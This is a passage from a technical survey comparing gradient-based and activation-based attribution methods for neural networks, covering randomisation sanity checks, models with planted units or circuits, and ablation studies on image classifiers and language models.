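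Their reply succeeds for signed maps, and they don't claim that it makes integrated gradients trustworthy. For rankings by absolute value, the original criticism still holds in a weaker form, since a correlation of about 0.4 remains even without the black pixels. A signed correlation of zero is also weak evidence of quality, because it shows only that the scores changed with the weights, not that they were right before the change.

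### Large activations survive below the random layers

Randomising a network from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact until late in the process. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that large activations in those layers will probably still contribute strongly to the output.

Consider one ReLU neuron just above the intact layers, with new incoming weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. Divide its inputs into a large set and a small set, so that every activation in the large set is at least K times every activation in the small set. Theorem 2 of the paper gives an upper bound on the probability that the small set contributes at least as much as the large set, given that the large set's contribution is positive:

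P ≤ ½ − (1/π)·arctan(K / √(n_S / n_L))

where n_S and n_L are the numbers of units in the small and large sets.

The proof takes three steps:

1. Each set's contribution is a sum of fixed activations times normal weights, so it is also normal. It has mean zero, and its standard deviation is proportional to √Σx², where x runs over the activations in the set.
2. The ratio of two independent normal variables with mean zero follows a Cauchy distribution, whose scale is the ratio of their standard deviations. Here the scale is at most √(n_S / n_L) / K.
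3. The small set matches the large one if the ratio is at least 1, and the formula gives the Cauchy probability of that.

For two sets of equal size and K = 5, the bound is ½ − arctan(5)/π = 0.5 − 0.437 = 0.063, so the small set's contribution matches the large set's at most about 6% of the time. In a ranking by absolute value, the bound doubles to 0.126, because the small set's contribution can also match the large set's with the opposite sign.

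The bound is much weaker if the small units are numerous:

| K | Small units per large unit | Bound for total contributions | Bound for average contributions per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.250 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.148 | 0.006 |

When small units outnumber large ones twenty-five to one, their total contribution can exceed that of the large units fairly often, but their average contribution rarely exceeds the large units' average. The average determines how bright a region looks in a saliency map. Binder and colleagues estimated the probability bound for totals from the activations of three trained image classifiers and found rather low values.

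The theorem covers a single neuron, and the evidence for whole networks is less formal. Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, another image classifier. They made saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among each neuron's inputs according to their contributions. The maps highlighted many of the same details before and after randomisation, such as facial features and the outline of a fish, while grass and the surface of a lake remained unimportant.

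The theorem describes the randomised network, and activation size may matter less in the trained one. Suppose two ReLU units in the trained network have activations of 20 and 2 and outgoing weights of 0.03 and 0.3, so each contributes 0.6. If both weights are replaced with draws from the same distribution, the first unit's contribution will typically be ten times the second's. Randomising the upper layers removes any compensation the trained weights made for the arbitrary scales of hidden units, so it can make a ranking follow activation size more closely than before.

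#### Other things that survive

If the intact lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on it, whatever the upper weights are. An accurate map must then score that pixel low both before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more alike.

Skip connections have a similar effect, because they carry a signal past the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections, the new class scores correlated strongly with the original ones. When the layer was near the output, the LRP maps hardly changed, which is how accurate maps should behave when the model's output has changed little.

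### Noisy maps score well

If a test favours methods whose maps change after randomisation, a method that returns independent noise every time scores very well, because its maps before and after randomisation correlate at about zero. Binder and colleagues prove that uncorrelated noise gets the best expected score for several similarity measures, as long as maps with negative correlations are excluded.

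One of these measures scales both maps to the same average squared value and takes the mean squared difference. It equals 2 for unrelated maps that average zero, and the plain gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2 in the experiments. They may have scored well because they depend strongly on the weights or because their gradients are noisy, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

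Binder and colleagues then compared the methods by occlusion, a form of ablation that covers parts of the image. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy. Guided Backpropagation (a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative values when passing the gradient back through each ReLU) and several versions of LRP did much better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Guided Backpropagation had done much worse than those three methods on the randomisation test.

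The occlusion results don't prove that Guided Backpropagation explains the model. Many ImageNet photographs show a single object near the centre, so a method that only outlines objects could find patches that matter to almost any good classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared Guided Backpropagation's maps of a hand X-ray for a trained network and one with random weights, and found them virtually indistinguishable. Using a blurred copy as the replacement may also favour some methods over others.

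Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test should be used only to check whether the weights affect the map at all. Among methods that pass, a larger change in the map doesn't mean a better explanation.

### The task can cause a failure

The images can also make the maps from a trained and a random network look alike. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A random network that responds to the digit's shape could give nearly the same map as a trained one, and both maps could be correct. In that case, the similarity could not be used to judge the saliency method.

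They treat the task as a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network learns and which images appear in the test. Their remedy is to average over several tasks t:

effect on the map of image x = Σₜ P(t given x) × (map from a network trained on t − map from a random network)

For example, they created a second task by removing the bottom half of each digit in half the images and training a network to detect the removal. If both tasks are equally common, an intact digit comes from the ordinary task with probability 2/3 and from the new one with probability 1/3. Guided Backpropagation shows almost no difference between trained and random networks on the ordinary task but a clear difference on the new one, so the average difference across the two tasks isn't zero and the method passes.

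Two further experiments used images with more than one object. In one, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. In the other, they trained a network on pairs of photographs placed side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one photograph determined the label. This network was about 77% accurate. In both experiments, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, while a random network's maps looked clearly different.

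These results weaken the case against Guided Backpropagation, but they don't support gradient × input, which Yona and Greenfeld didn't test. Changing the task doesn't change the pixel values. In the half-digit task, the blank lower half is the evidence that something is missing, but gradient × input must score every black pixel there as zero. A method can also pass the averaged test by responding to the model on just one task. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

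### Later versions of the test

Some later work makes the test pass or fail. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) randomises one layer at a time and compares maps by structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images. A method counts as sensitive to a layer if the similarity falls below 0.99. This avoids ranking methods by how much their maps change, but even slight noise can push the similarity below 0.99.

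Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two other repairs. The first reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image before comparing them, and randomises the layers from the input upwards so that strongly active features in the lower layers disappear first. With averaging, the gradient-based maps changed less under randomisation, as expected if noise had been improving their scores. But the largest gap between methods only fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

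The second repair randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

To compute the entropy, Hedström and colleagues sort the scores in a map into bins and add up −p·log p, where p is the share of scores in each bin. The entropy is zero if all scores fall into one bin and highest if they spread evenly across the bins. If the entropy rises from 1.5 to 1.8, the method's score is 0.2.

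Comparing the entropy of the score histograms avoids comparing the two maps pixel by pixel, but it discards the position of each score, which is needed to study activation size. Moving the scores to different pixels leaves the entropy unchanged, so entropy can't show whether a randomised map still follows the image. Zero pixels also limit how far the entropy can rise. If 80% of the pixels are zero, gradient × input gives them all a score of zero, so at least 80% of the scores fall into one bin. With 100 bins, the entropy then can't exceed 1.42 nats, while a map without this restriction can reach 4.61.

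The two repairs improved reliability somewhat. Hedström and colleagues rated each version of the test from 0 to 1 on how well it withstood small disturbances and detected large ones. The original test never came first in 16 comparisons. However, the best score for any version was only 0.74, and the entropy test sometimes ranked a random map above a real method. It also ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient-based methods, the opposite of the 2018 result. Every method's output changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so every method passed when the test was scored as yes or no.

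*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still used the original form of the test, randomising the last three layers of VGG-16 to compare three new methods with existing ones. One of the new methods gave almost the same ranking after randomisation, with a Spearman coefficient of about 1.00. The other two changed more than every existing method in the comparison, which the paper presents as evidence that they depend exceptionally strongly on the learned weights. Binder and colleagues' results don't support that conclusion, because noise could produce the same change. Sarpong and Commey more cautiously describe randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient.

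In *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a broader criterion for judging explanations, based on how well they align with the model.

### What each control keeps fixed

To isolate the effect of activation size, a control has to keep the activations and remove everything else. The experiments differ in how far they do this:

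| What the control randomises | Activations of the scored units | Source of the new gradients | What can keep the ranking similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Unchanged | Noise | Activation size |
| Weights above the scored layer | Unchanged | Untrained layers | Activation size and architecture |
| All weights, when scoring pixels | Unchanged | An untrained network | Pixel values, architecture and edges in the image |
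| All weights, when scoring hidden units | Changed | An untrained network | Architecture |
| Training labels, when scoring pixels | Unchanged | A network that memorised shuffled labels | Pixel values, architecture and whatever the network learned |

Only the random-gradient control can show that the surviving agreement comes from activation size alone. Suppose a product ranking has a correlation of 0.9 with the ranking computed after weight randomisation. Large activations could be responsible, but so could a skip connection or the edges in a photograph. If the correlation is 0.9 after the gradients are replaced with independent noise, only the activations can explain it.

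*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) found in a deletion test that maps from a completely randomised model did slightly better than maps of random numbers. This suggests that the architecture contributes some information even without training.

The controls differ most for hidden units. Changing the weights changes the hidden units' values but not the pixels', and a unit in a random network has no particular connection to the unit with the same number in the trained one. For sparse autoencoder latents, the researcher also has to train a new autoencoder, which has a new set of latents.

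*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of Pythia language models with up to 7 billion parameters. It scored each latent by how well a language model could use a written explanation of it to recognise text that activates the latent. The scores were similar for trained and randomised models, so a list of latents with convincing explanations is weak evidence that the model has learned anything. Unlike this experiment, a random-gradient control can show whether a saliency ranking follows activation size, because it keeps the same latents with the same activations on the same prompt.

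The random-gradient control has a weakness with hidden units, because its result depends on their arbitrary scales. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes its random-gradient score but leaves its real score unchanged.

Randomising the gradients also can't show whether a method depends on what the model has learned. Replacing Guided Backpropagation's modified gradients with noise would completely change its map, so the method would seem to depend heavily on them. But the method produced nearly the same map of the X-ray whether or not the network had been trained, which only randomising the weights could reveal.

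## Tests on models where the right answer is known

Randomising gradients or weights can show what a ranking depends on, but not whether it is correct. To test that, researchers need a model for which they already know the correct answer. If they build the model so that some units can't affect the output, any credit a method gives those units is an error. They can also give those units very large activations, so that a score that only follows activation size will rank them at the top.

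### A test with planted units

The smallest useful version has four ReLU units and one output:

output = 0·A + 5·B + 0.5·C − 0.5·D

A has a large activation but no outgoing weight, and B has a small activation and a large weight. C and D read the same input, so their activations are always equal and their contributions cancel. Suppose the activations are 100, 1, 80 and 80, which makes the output 5:

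| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Product | Loss from zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 80 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 80 | −0.5 | −40 | −40 |
| C and D together | | | 0 | 0 |

The activation ranking puts A first, which is wrong under any definition of importance because changing A cannot affect the output. The gradient and the product are both zero for A, however large its activation is.

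Zeroing either C or D alone changes the output by 40, eight times the effect of zeroing B, and the products predict this exactly. But zeroing both changes nothing, so the product ranking is right about single ablations but misleading for someone looking for the set of units that produces the output of 5. More accurate estimates of single effects wouldn't help, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* warns that low error on isolated components doesn't guarantee that a set of them will reproduce the behaviour. Scoring the input that C and D share does help, because its two paths to the output cancel, which makes its gradient zero.

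The plain gradient's ranking depends on the units' arbitrary scales. The plain gradient seems to do best here, with B first, C and D far behind and A last, but rescaling C and D to activations of 1 would make their gradients 40 and −40 and move them ahead of B.

Adding a fifth unit, E, that saturates improves the test. E has an activation of 50 and contributes min(E, 10) to the output. Its gradient and gradient-times-activation score are both zero, like A's, but setting E to zero lowers the output by 10. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline correctly gives E a score of 10. Without E, a method could look perfect just by giving no credit to units with a zero gradient.

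### Photographs that can't affect the output

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) builds something like unit A from whole photographs. Its test, DiFull, arranges four photographs in a two-by-two grid. Each photograph passes through the classifier's convolutional layers separately and then through its own copy of the final classification layers, so the class score for the top-left cell depends only on that cell. Blacking out the other three cells would give a weaker guarantee, because the shape or position of a blank patch can still influence a classifier.

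The measure is the share of positive attribution that falls in the connected cell:

localisation score = positive attribution in the connected cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the classifier recognised with at least 99% confidence, and made 2,000 maps per method. They put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom-right cell to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class, whether or not the model uses it.

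Gradient × input and integrated gradients scored almost perfectly at every layer, because the disconnected cells have gradients of exactly zero. Grad-CAM and several related methods that give each channel a single weight did badly at the input layer. Their maps were strong in all four cells and, Rao and colleagues report, appeared to highlight edges whatever the class of the photograph. The paper first describes this pattern for an ordinary version of the grid, in which every cell can affect the output. These methods had a median score below 0.25 on that grid, and their maps in DiFull looked similar.

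Grad-CAM's result at the input layer was almost inevitable. The channels there are the red, green and blue values of the photograph, so the gradients determine only three weights, and all the detail in the map comes from the photograph. Grad-CAM is normally used at a late layer, so this tests the formula outside its normal use.

Averaging the gradient over the image causes a second problem, which remains at later layers. Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 in a connected cell and 30 in a disconnected one, with gradients of 0.4 and 0. Gradient × activation gives 4 and 0. Grad-CAM uses the average gradient, 0.2, for both cells and gives 2 and 6. The disconnected cell can't affect the output, but it gets three quarters of the credit because its activation is larger.

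At the final convolutional layer, Grad-CAM located the right cell well in the ordinary grid, and gradient × activation did about equally well. Channels at this depth respond to whole objects more than to edges, so one that responds to dogs is mostly inactive on a photograph of a boat. In DiFull, however, Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one was connected. Its better results at the final layer therefore come largely from more selective activations. Layer-CAM, a variant that doesn't average the gradients, made neither mistake in DiFull, which is good evidence that the averaging causes them.

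Gradient × input did much worse on the ordinary grid. At the input layer, its positive attribution was almost as likely to fall in the wrong cells as in the right one. But the correct answer is uncertain in this version. In one grid with two breeds of dog, covering one dog changed the class score for the other, so a map that highlights both may be accurate.

DiFull can't test how a method ranks pixels within the connected cell, because nobody knows which of those pixels matter. If one replaced the gradients in that cell with random numbers and left those outside it at zero, gradient × input would still score 1. Its perfect score therefore can't rule out that brightness determines the ranking within the cell. Rao and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), which extends their work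 to seven classifiers.

The extension also includes a cancelling pair like C and D. Rao and colleagues inserted a layer with two extra neurons that sum the activations from all the disconnected cells, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The two cancel in the next layer, so the model's outputs stay the same. A version of LRP that passes credit only through positive contributions then assigned nearly all the credit to the disconnected cells. Gradient × input would be unaffected at the pixels, because the two paths cancel in the gradient. If it were computed at the inserted layer instead, the two neurons would get large products with opposite signs.

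### Plain gradients can fail too

The errors in the grid came from activations, so ranking by the plain gradient might be safer. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested this with images made of two blocks. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same square pattern in every image and carries no information about the class. Each block is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

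Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and setting the whole null block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. They tested this explanation by training new networks on images with the digit always at the top. The gradients of those networks highlighted the digit but little of the null block.

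They also proved a version of the result for simplified data and an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. In the simplest case there are ten inputs. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are zero. For the classifier in their proof, the gradient has the same size at all of the first five inputs and is zero at the last five. On this data, the classifier in effect adds up the first five inputs. If the signal is a 1 at the third input, we get (up to a constant factor):

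| Input | Value | Gradient | Product | Loss from zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First, second, fourth and fifth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sixth to tenth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since changing any of the first five inputs would change the output, but it can't identify which input determined this prediction. Multiplying the gradient by the activation does identify that input, so removing the activation factor would make the attribution worse here.

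Multiplying by the input works here only because the other inputs are exactly zero. In the image experiment, the null block contains bright lines, and integrated gradients also highlighted it, even though that method multiplies by the input. SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and occlusion highlighted it too.

Occlusion highlighted the null block, which can happen only if covering parts of it changes the class score. The block probably did affect the score, but too little to change the predicted class. If so, attributing some of the score to the block isn't wrong. Shah and colleagues could guarantee that the null block contains no information about the label, which is weaker than DiFull's guarantee that a cell has no effect on the output.

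Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes chosen to mislead it, removed most of the leakage. The trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. For the ten-input data, Shah and colleagues conjecture that such a network has separate neurons for each input, which respond only if the input is above 1/3 or below −1/3. An input of zero would not activate its neurons, so its gradient would be zero. They haven't proved that training leads to this network, but two of its expected properties appeared in experiments.

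Shah and colleagues found a similar difference on ordinary photographs, where the correct answer is unknown. They retrained one network on only the 20% of pixels with the largest gradients and another on the 20% with the smallest, then compared their accuracy. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the first network should do much better. For three types of classifier with ordinary training, its advantage was about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points. With adversarial training, it was about 15. The comparison assumes that the retrained networks use the same features as the original, and they may not. Still, how well gradients identify important pixels seems to depend on how the model was trained as well as on the formula.

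### Transformers with planted circuits

For language models, the known answer is usually a circuit, meaning the components and connections that produce a particular behaviour. In a trained model, researchers check a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of the methods, so a model with a known circuit is a useful second check.

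Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known. But most weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero, so it is poorly suited to studying the effect of activation size. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 of them from Tracr. During training, they copied the activation of a component in the circuit from one input into the run on another, and rewarded the network if its output changed as the program's would. They also did this with components outside the circuit, but penalised any change in the output. The trained weights look much more like those of an ordinary transformer than compiled weights do.

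Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of these models. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random connection inside the circuit ranks above a random one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. ACDC, which removes connections one by one with real interventions, did significantly better than every other method except attribution patching with integrated gradients. Ordinary attribution patching did poorly.

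They suggest this is because the gradients in these models were very small. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor wouldn't change a ranking, so the gradients must have shrunk by different amounts, as they do when some parts of the network saturate. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also gives saturation as the reason for averaging gradients along a path, and unit E in the planted test is a small example of saturation.

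Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods on one transformer with a planted circuit and on several trained language models. In both cases the task was to choose the right name in a sentence. For the trained models, they kept the highest-scoring connections, replaced the others with their activations on a different prompt, and measured how far the behaviour departed from the full model's. They combined the results over many circuit sizes, and 0 is the best score:

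| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged along a path between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
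| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |

Of the methods compared here, information flow routes is the closest to an activation ranking. It uses no gradients and scores a connection by how similar the sender's output vector is to the receiver's input vector. The receiver's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so a sender with a very long output vector will tend to resemble that sum. The method almost matched attribution patching on the planted circuit, but it was far worse on the trained models and did worse than random scores on two of them.

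The results for the trained models strongly suggest that the gradient does add something meaningful, at least for this task. The planted circuit alone might suggest that it adds almost nothing, but that result comes from a single small model in which random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so a gap of 0.02 between two methods means very little.

### How far the results carry over

Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst case, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in such small models won't give faithful results in the largest ones. It is hard to be confident in that inference, because exact patching scored well below chance on the planted circuit but had the best result in the table on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues think the poor scores may be because they could only run a smaller number of examples, or because single effects don't predict joint ones.

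The planted answer can also depend on the baseline. InterpBench penalises components outside the circuit only if swapping their activations between inputs changes the output, so these components may still add a constant. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their means, only components in the circuit had an effect, but when they used zeros, some components outside it did too. A score with a zero baseline could therefore be right to rank a component with a large constant output highly, because zeroing it changes the model's output, but the benchmark would count this as a mistake.

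*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes the concern that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers. A compiled model implements whatever its author wrote, and *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out that this may differ from what training would have produced. The InterpBench models are also tiny, and each performs only one task. The one for choosing names has six layers and a running vector of 64 numbers, so it is a poor guide to the massive activations in large language models. Neither InterpBench nor MIB includes ranking by activation size as a method, although it would be easy to add.

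Some of the problems with the gradient also appear outside the benchmarks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, which covers models from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70M, reports that attribution patching scores can correlate negatively with measured effects once training has converged. This fits the very small gradients that Gupta and colleagues saw in models trained to perfect accuracy.

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by adding units to the trained model under study. Adding an unconnected neuron like A, or a cancelling pair like C and D, leaves every output unchanged. Any method that gives credit to the unconnected neuron then fails on the real model, with its own activations and gradients. Passing is much weaker evidence, because the correct scores for the model's original units are still unknown.

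## Ablation comparisons of the two rankings

Researchers can measure the effect of removing a unit from a trained model even when they don't know the correct scores. To compare the two rankings, they score the same units with and without the gradient, ablate them, and check which ranking better predicts the effects. Nearly all of these experiments ablate units by setting them to zero. Gradient × activation estimates the effect of doing that, so the experiments favor it over other scores.

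### Channels in image classifiers

One of the oldest comparisons is also one of the most direct. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues removed the channels of an image classifier one at a time and recorded the absolute change in the loss, the error that training minimises. They then ranked the same channels by several cheaper scores and computed Spearman's coefficient between each ranking and the measured effects. They did this for VGG-16 and for AlexNet, an older classifier. In four of the five cases, they had retrained the network to recognise species of birds or flowers. The coefficients below are for rankings within each layer:

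| Network and images | Size of the channel's weights | Mean activation | Gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

In the retrained networks, mean activation predicts the effect of removal fairly well, and gradient × activation does better by 0.09 to 0.24. On ImageNet, mean activation is almost useless, but the size of the weights, which depends on neither activations nor gradients, predicts the effect about as well as gradient × activation.

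The advantage also varies between layers of the same network. In VGG-16 trained on birds, the coefficients in the first layer were 0.65 for mean activation and 0.95 for gradient × activation. In the last convolutional layer, both were 0.77, so using the gradient did not make the ranking more accurate there.

Ranking the channels of all layers in a single list reversed the result for VGG-16, so the gradient seemed to make the ranking worse. Mean activation had a coefficient of 0.35 on birds and 0.53 on flowers, while gradient × activation had 0.14 and 0.02. The typical size of the product differs between layers, so the raw scores put too many channels from some layers at the top. Molchanov and colleagues corrected this by dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. Gradient × activation then had the higher coefficient again, by 0.73 to 0.64 on birds and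 0.70 to 0.66 on flowers.

A weighted sum of the product and mean activation improved the correlation only negligibly, even with the best weights, so activation size adds little information beyond the product. But among the 10% of channels with the smallest products, the product followed activation much more closely than it followed the gradient. Pruning by the product removes those channels first, so its early steps may differ little from pruning by activation.

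In the pruning runs, Molchanov and colleagues removed one channel at a time and briefly retrained the network after each removal. On the bird images, pruning by gradient × activation gave the highest accuracy over nearly the whole range. However, retraining can hide differences between rankings. For AlexNet on ImageNet, removing the same number of channels at random lowered accuracy by only 1 to 10 percentage points more.

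#### The average product is zero after training

The correlations are less automatic than they look, because the first-order estimate can't rank channels by their effect on the average training loss. Suppose a unit with activation a feeds neuron j in the next layer through the weight vⱼ, and let δⱼ be the gradient of the loss at that neuron's input. On one example, the derivative of the loss with respect to vⱼ is a·δⱼ, and the unit's own gradient is g = Σ vⱼ·δⱼ. Once training has reached a minimum, the derivative for every weight averages zero over the training examples, so

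E[a·g] = Σ vⱼ·E[a·δⱼ] = 0

The first-order estimate is therefore zero for every unit. Molchanov and colleagues point out that the average tends to zero, so they take the absolute value on each example before averaging. If a unit's products are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ·√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so the score measures how much the product varies between examples.

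The sequel helps to explain why this variation predicts the effect of removal. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, multiply each channel by a gate, a constant equal to 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gate is the sum of a·g over the channel's positions, and setting the gate to 0 removes the channel. They square this derivative, average the squares, and show that the result estimates the Fisher information. For a model with accurate predicted probabilities, the Fisher information equals the average curvature of the loss. If the average slope is zero, changing the gate from 1 to 0 raises the loss by about half of this curvature:

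change in average loss ≈ ½·E[(a·g)²]

A score that contains only first derivatives can thus act as a second-order estimate of the effect of zeroing, but it relies on a different approximation from the usual one.

#### Before and after batch normalisation

The 2019 experiments also show how much the result depends on where one computes the product. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which adjusts each channel to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over a batch of images, then applies a learned scale and shift. For one set of layers in ResNet-18, a small image classifier, the score's rank correlation with measured importance was 0.955 when the gate came after batch normalisation, but only 0.275 when it came just before.

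A likely reason is the same invariance that makes products sum to zero before LayerNorm. Multiplying a channel by any positive number leaves its normalised values unchanged, so the gate's derivative for the batch is close to zero, even though setting the gate to zero removes all the variation in the channel. The products for single images needn't be zero, even though they cancel over the batch. This fits Molchanov and colleagues' finding that the correlation over all layers rose from 0.295 to 0.900 when they squared the products image by image before adding them up.

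On ImageNet, they compared the new score with the score from 2016 and with the learned scale of batch normalisation. That scale is the standard deviation of a channel's normalised activation, so ranking by it is close to an activation ranking, although it ignores the channel's mean. The table gives Spearman's coefficient with the measured importance:

| Network | New score, within layers | Scale, within layers | New score, all layers | Scale, all layers | 2016 score, all layers |
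|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.870 | 0.405 | 0.965 | 0.807 | 0.287 |
| VGG11-BN | 0.974 | 0.438 | 0.999 | 0.257 | 0.968 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.849 | 0.471 | 0.932 | 0.597 | 0.472 |

Within layers, the new score predicts importance far better than the spread of the activations does. Over all layers of ResNet-101, the scale alone reaches 0.807, while the 2016 score, which also multiplies activations by gradients, reaches 0.287. The paper attributes such failures to the 2016 score's assumption that all layers are equally important, which does not hold in networks with skip connections. Including the gradient therefore does not guarantee a better ranking than activation size would give.

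### Filters behind a single prediction

Pruning scores are averages over a whole dataset, whereas most saliency rankings concern one prediction. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (*How Important Is a Neuron?*, 2018) compared four importance scores for the filters (channels) of an Inception classifier on 100 ImageNet photographs. They ablated one filter at a time by making its bias so negative that its output was always zero, and recorded the drop in the predicted class's score.

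They were mainly interested in a new score, conductance, which measures how much of the integrated-gradients attribution passes through a hidden unit. As the input moves from the baseline to the actual image, a unit y also changes, and its conductance adds up the gradient times that change:

conductance of y = sum along the path of (gradient of the output with respect to y) × (change in y)

A competing score, internal influence, averages the same gradient along the path without multiplying by the unit's activation or its change. They also tested the scores on a small network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between each score and the ablation effect:

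| Score | Inception, photographs | Review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The gap between 0.07 and 0.92 is striking, but the four Inception correlations each come from a different set of filters. For each photograph and each score, Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated only the ten filters, out of 5,484, that the score ranked highest. A correlation of 0.07 means that, among the ten most active filters, the more active ones didn't tend to have larger effects. It doesn't measure whether those ten matter more than the rest. If all ten had activations near 50 and large effects, and every other filter had almost no effect, the activation ranking would have put the most important filters at the top and could still have a correlation of zero.

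The sign of the effect also lowers the figure for activation, because a ReLU filter's activation is never negative, but removing the filter may raise or lower the class score. In the review classifier, the positive and negative effects of different filters largely cancelled on most inputs. A fairer test of size alone would correlate activation with the absolute value of the effect, as Molchanov and colleagues did in 2016.

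The review classifier's structure explains the 0.99 for gradient × activation. Its filters feed a layer of only ten neurons and then the output, so little nonlinearity remains between a filter and the score, and a first-order estimate should be almost exact.

Leaving out the activation factor can be just as harmful as leaving out the gradient. When Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters in order of conductance, the predicted label changed after 3.7 filters on average, and only three of the 100 photographs needed more than ten. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the label for only five photographs. Dhamdhere and colleagues did not report this count for the activation ranking.

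### Sparse autoencoder latents in language models

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, made a similar comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They used a sparse autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on the model's middle layer. They prompted the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To answer, the model has to connect Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, the Lakers to California, and California to Sacramento.

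They took the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for "Sacramento" and "Albany" and multiplied it by each latent's activation. They also zeroed each active latent in turn to measure its actual effect. Eight of the ten latents with the highest products were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active latents.

The five latents with the largest ablation effects responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capital cities, Los Angeles and the Lakers. They were also the top five by the product, in a slightly different order, but by activation the Lakers latent ranked 70th and the California latent 97th.

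An overlap of three out of ten is still better than chance. Templeton and colleagues mention a latent ranked 162nd, so at least 162 were active on the prompt. Two unrelated lists of ten would share at most about 0.6 latents on average, so activation carries some information about the effects here.

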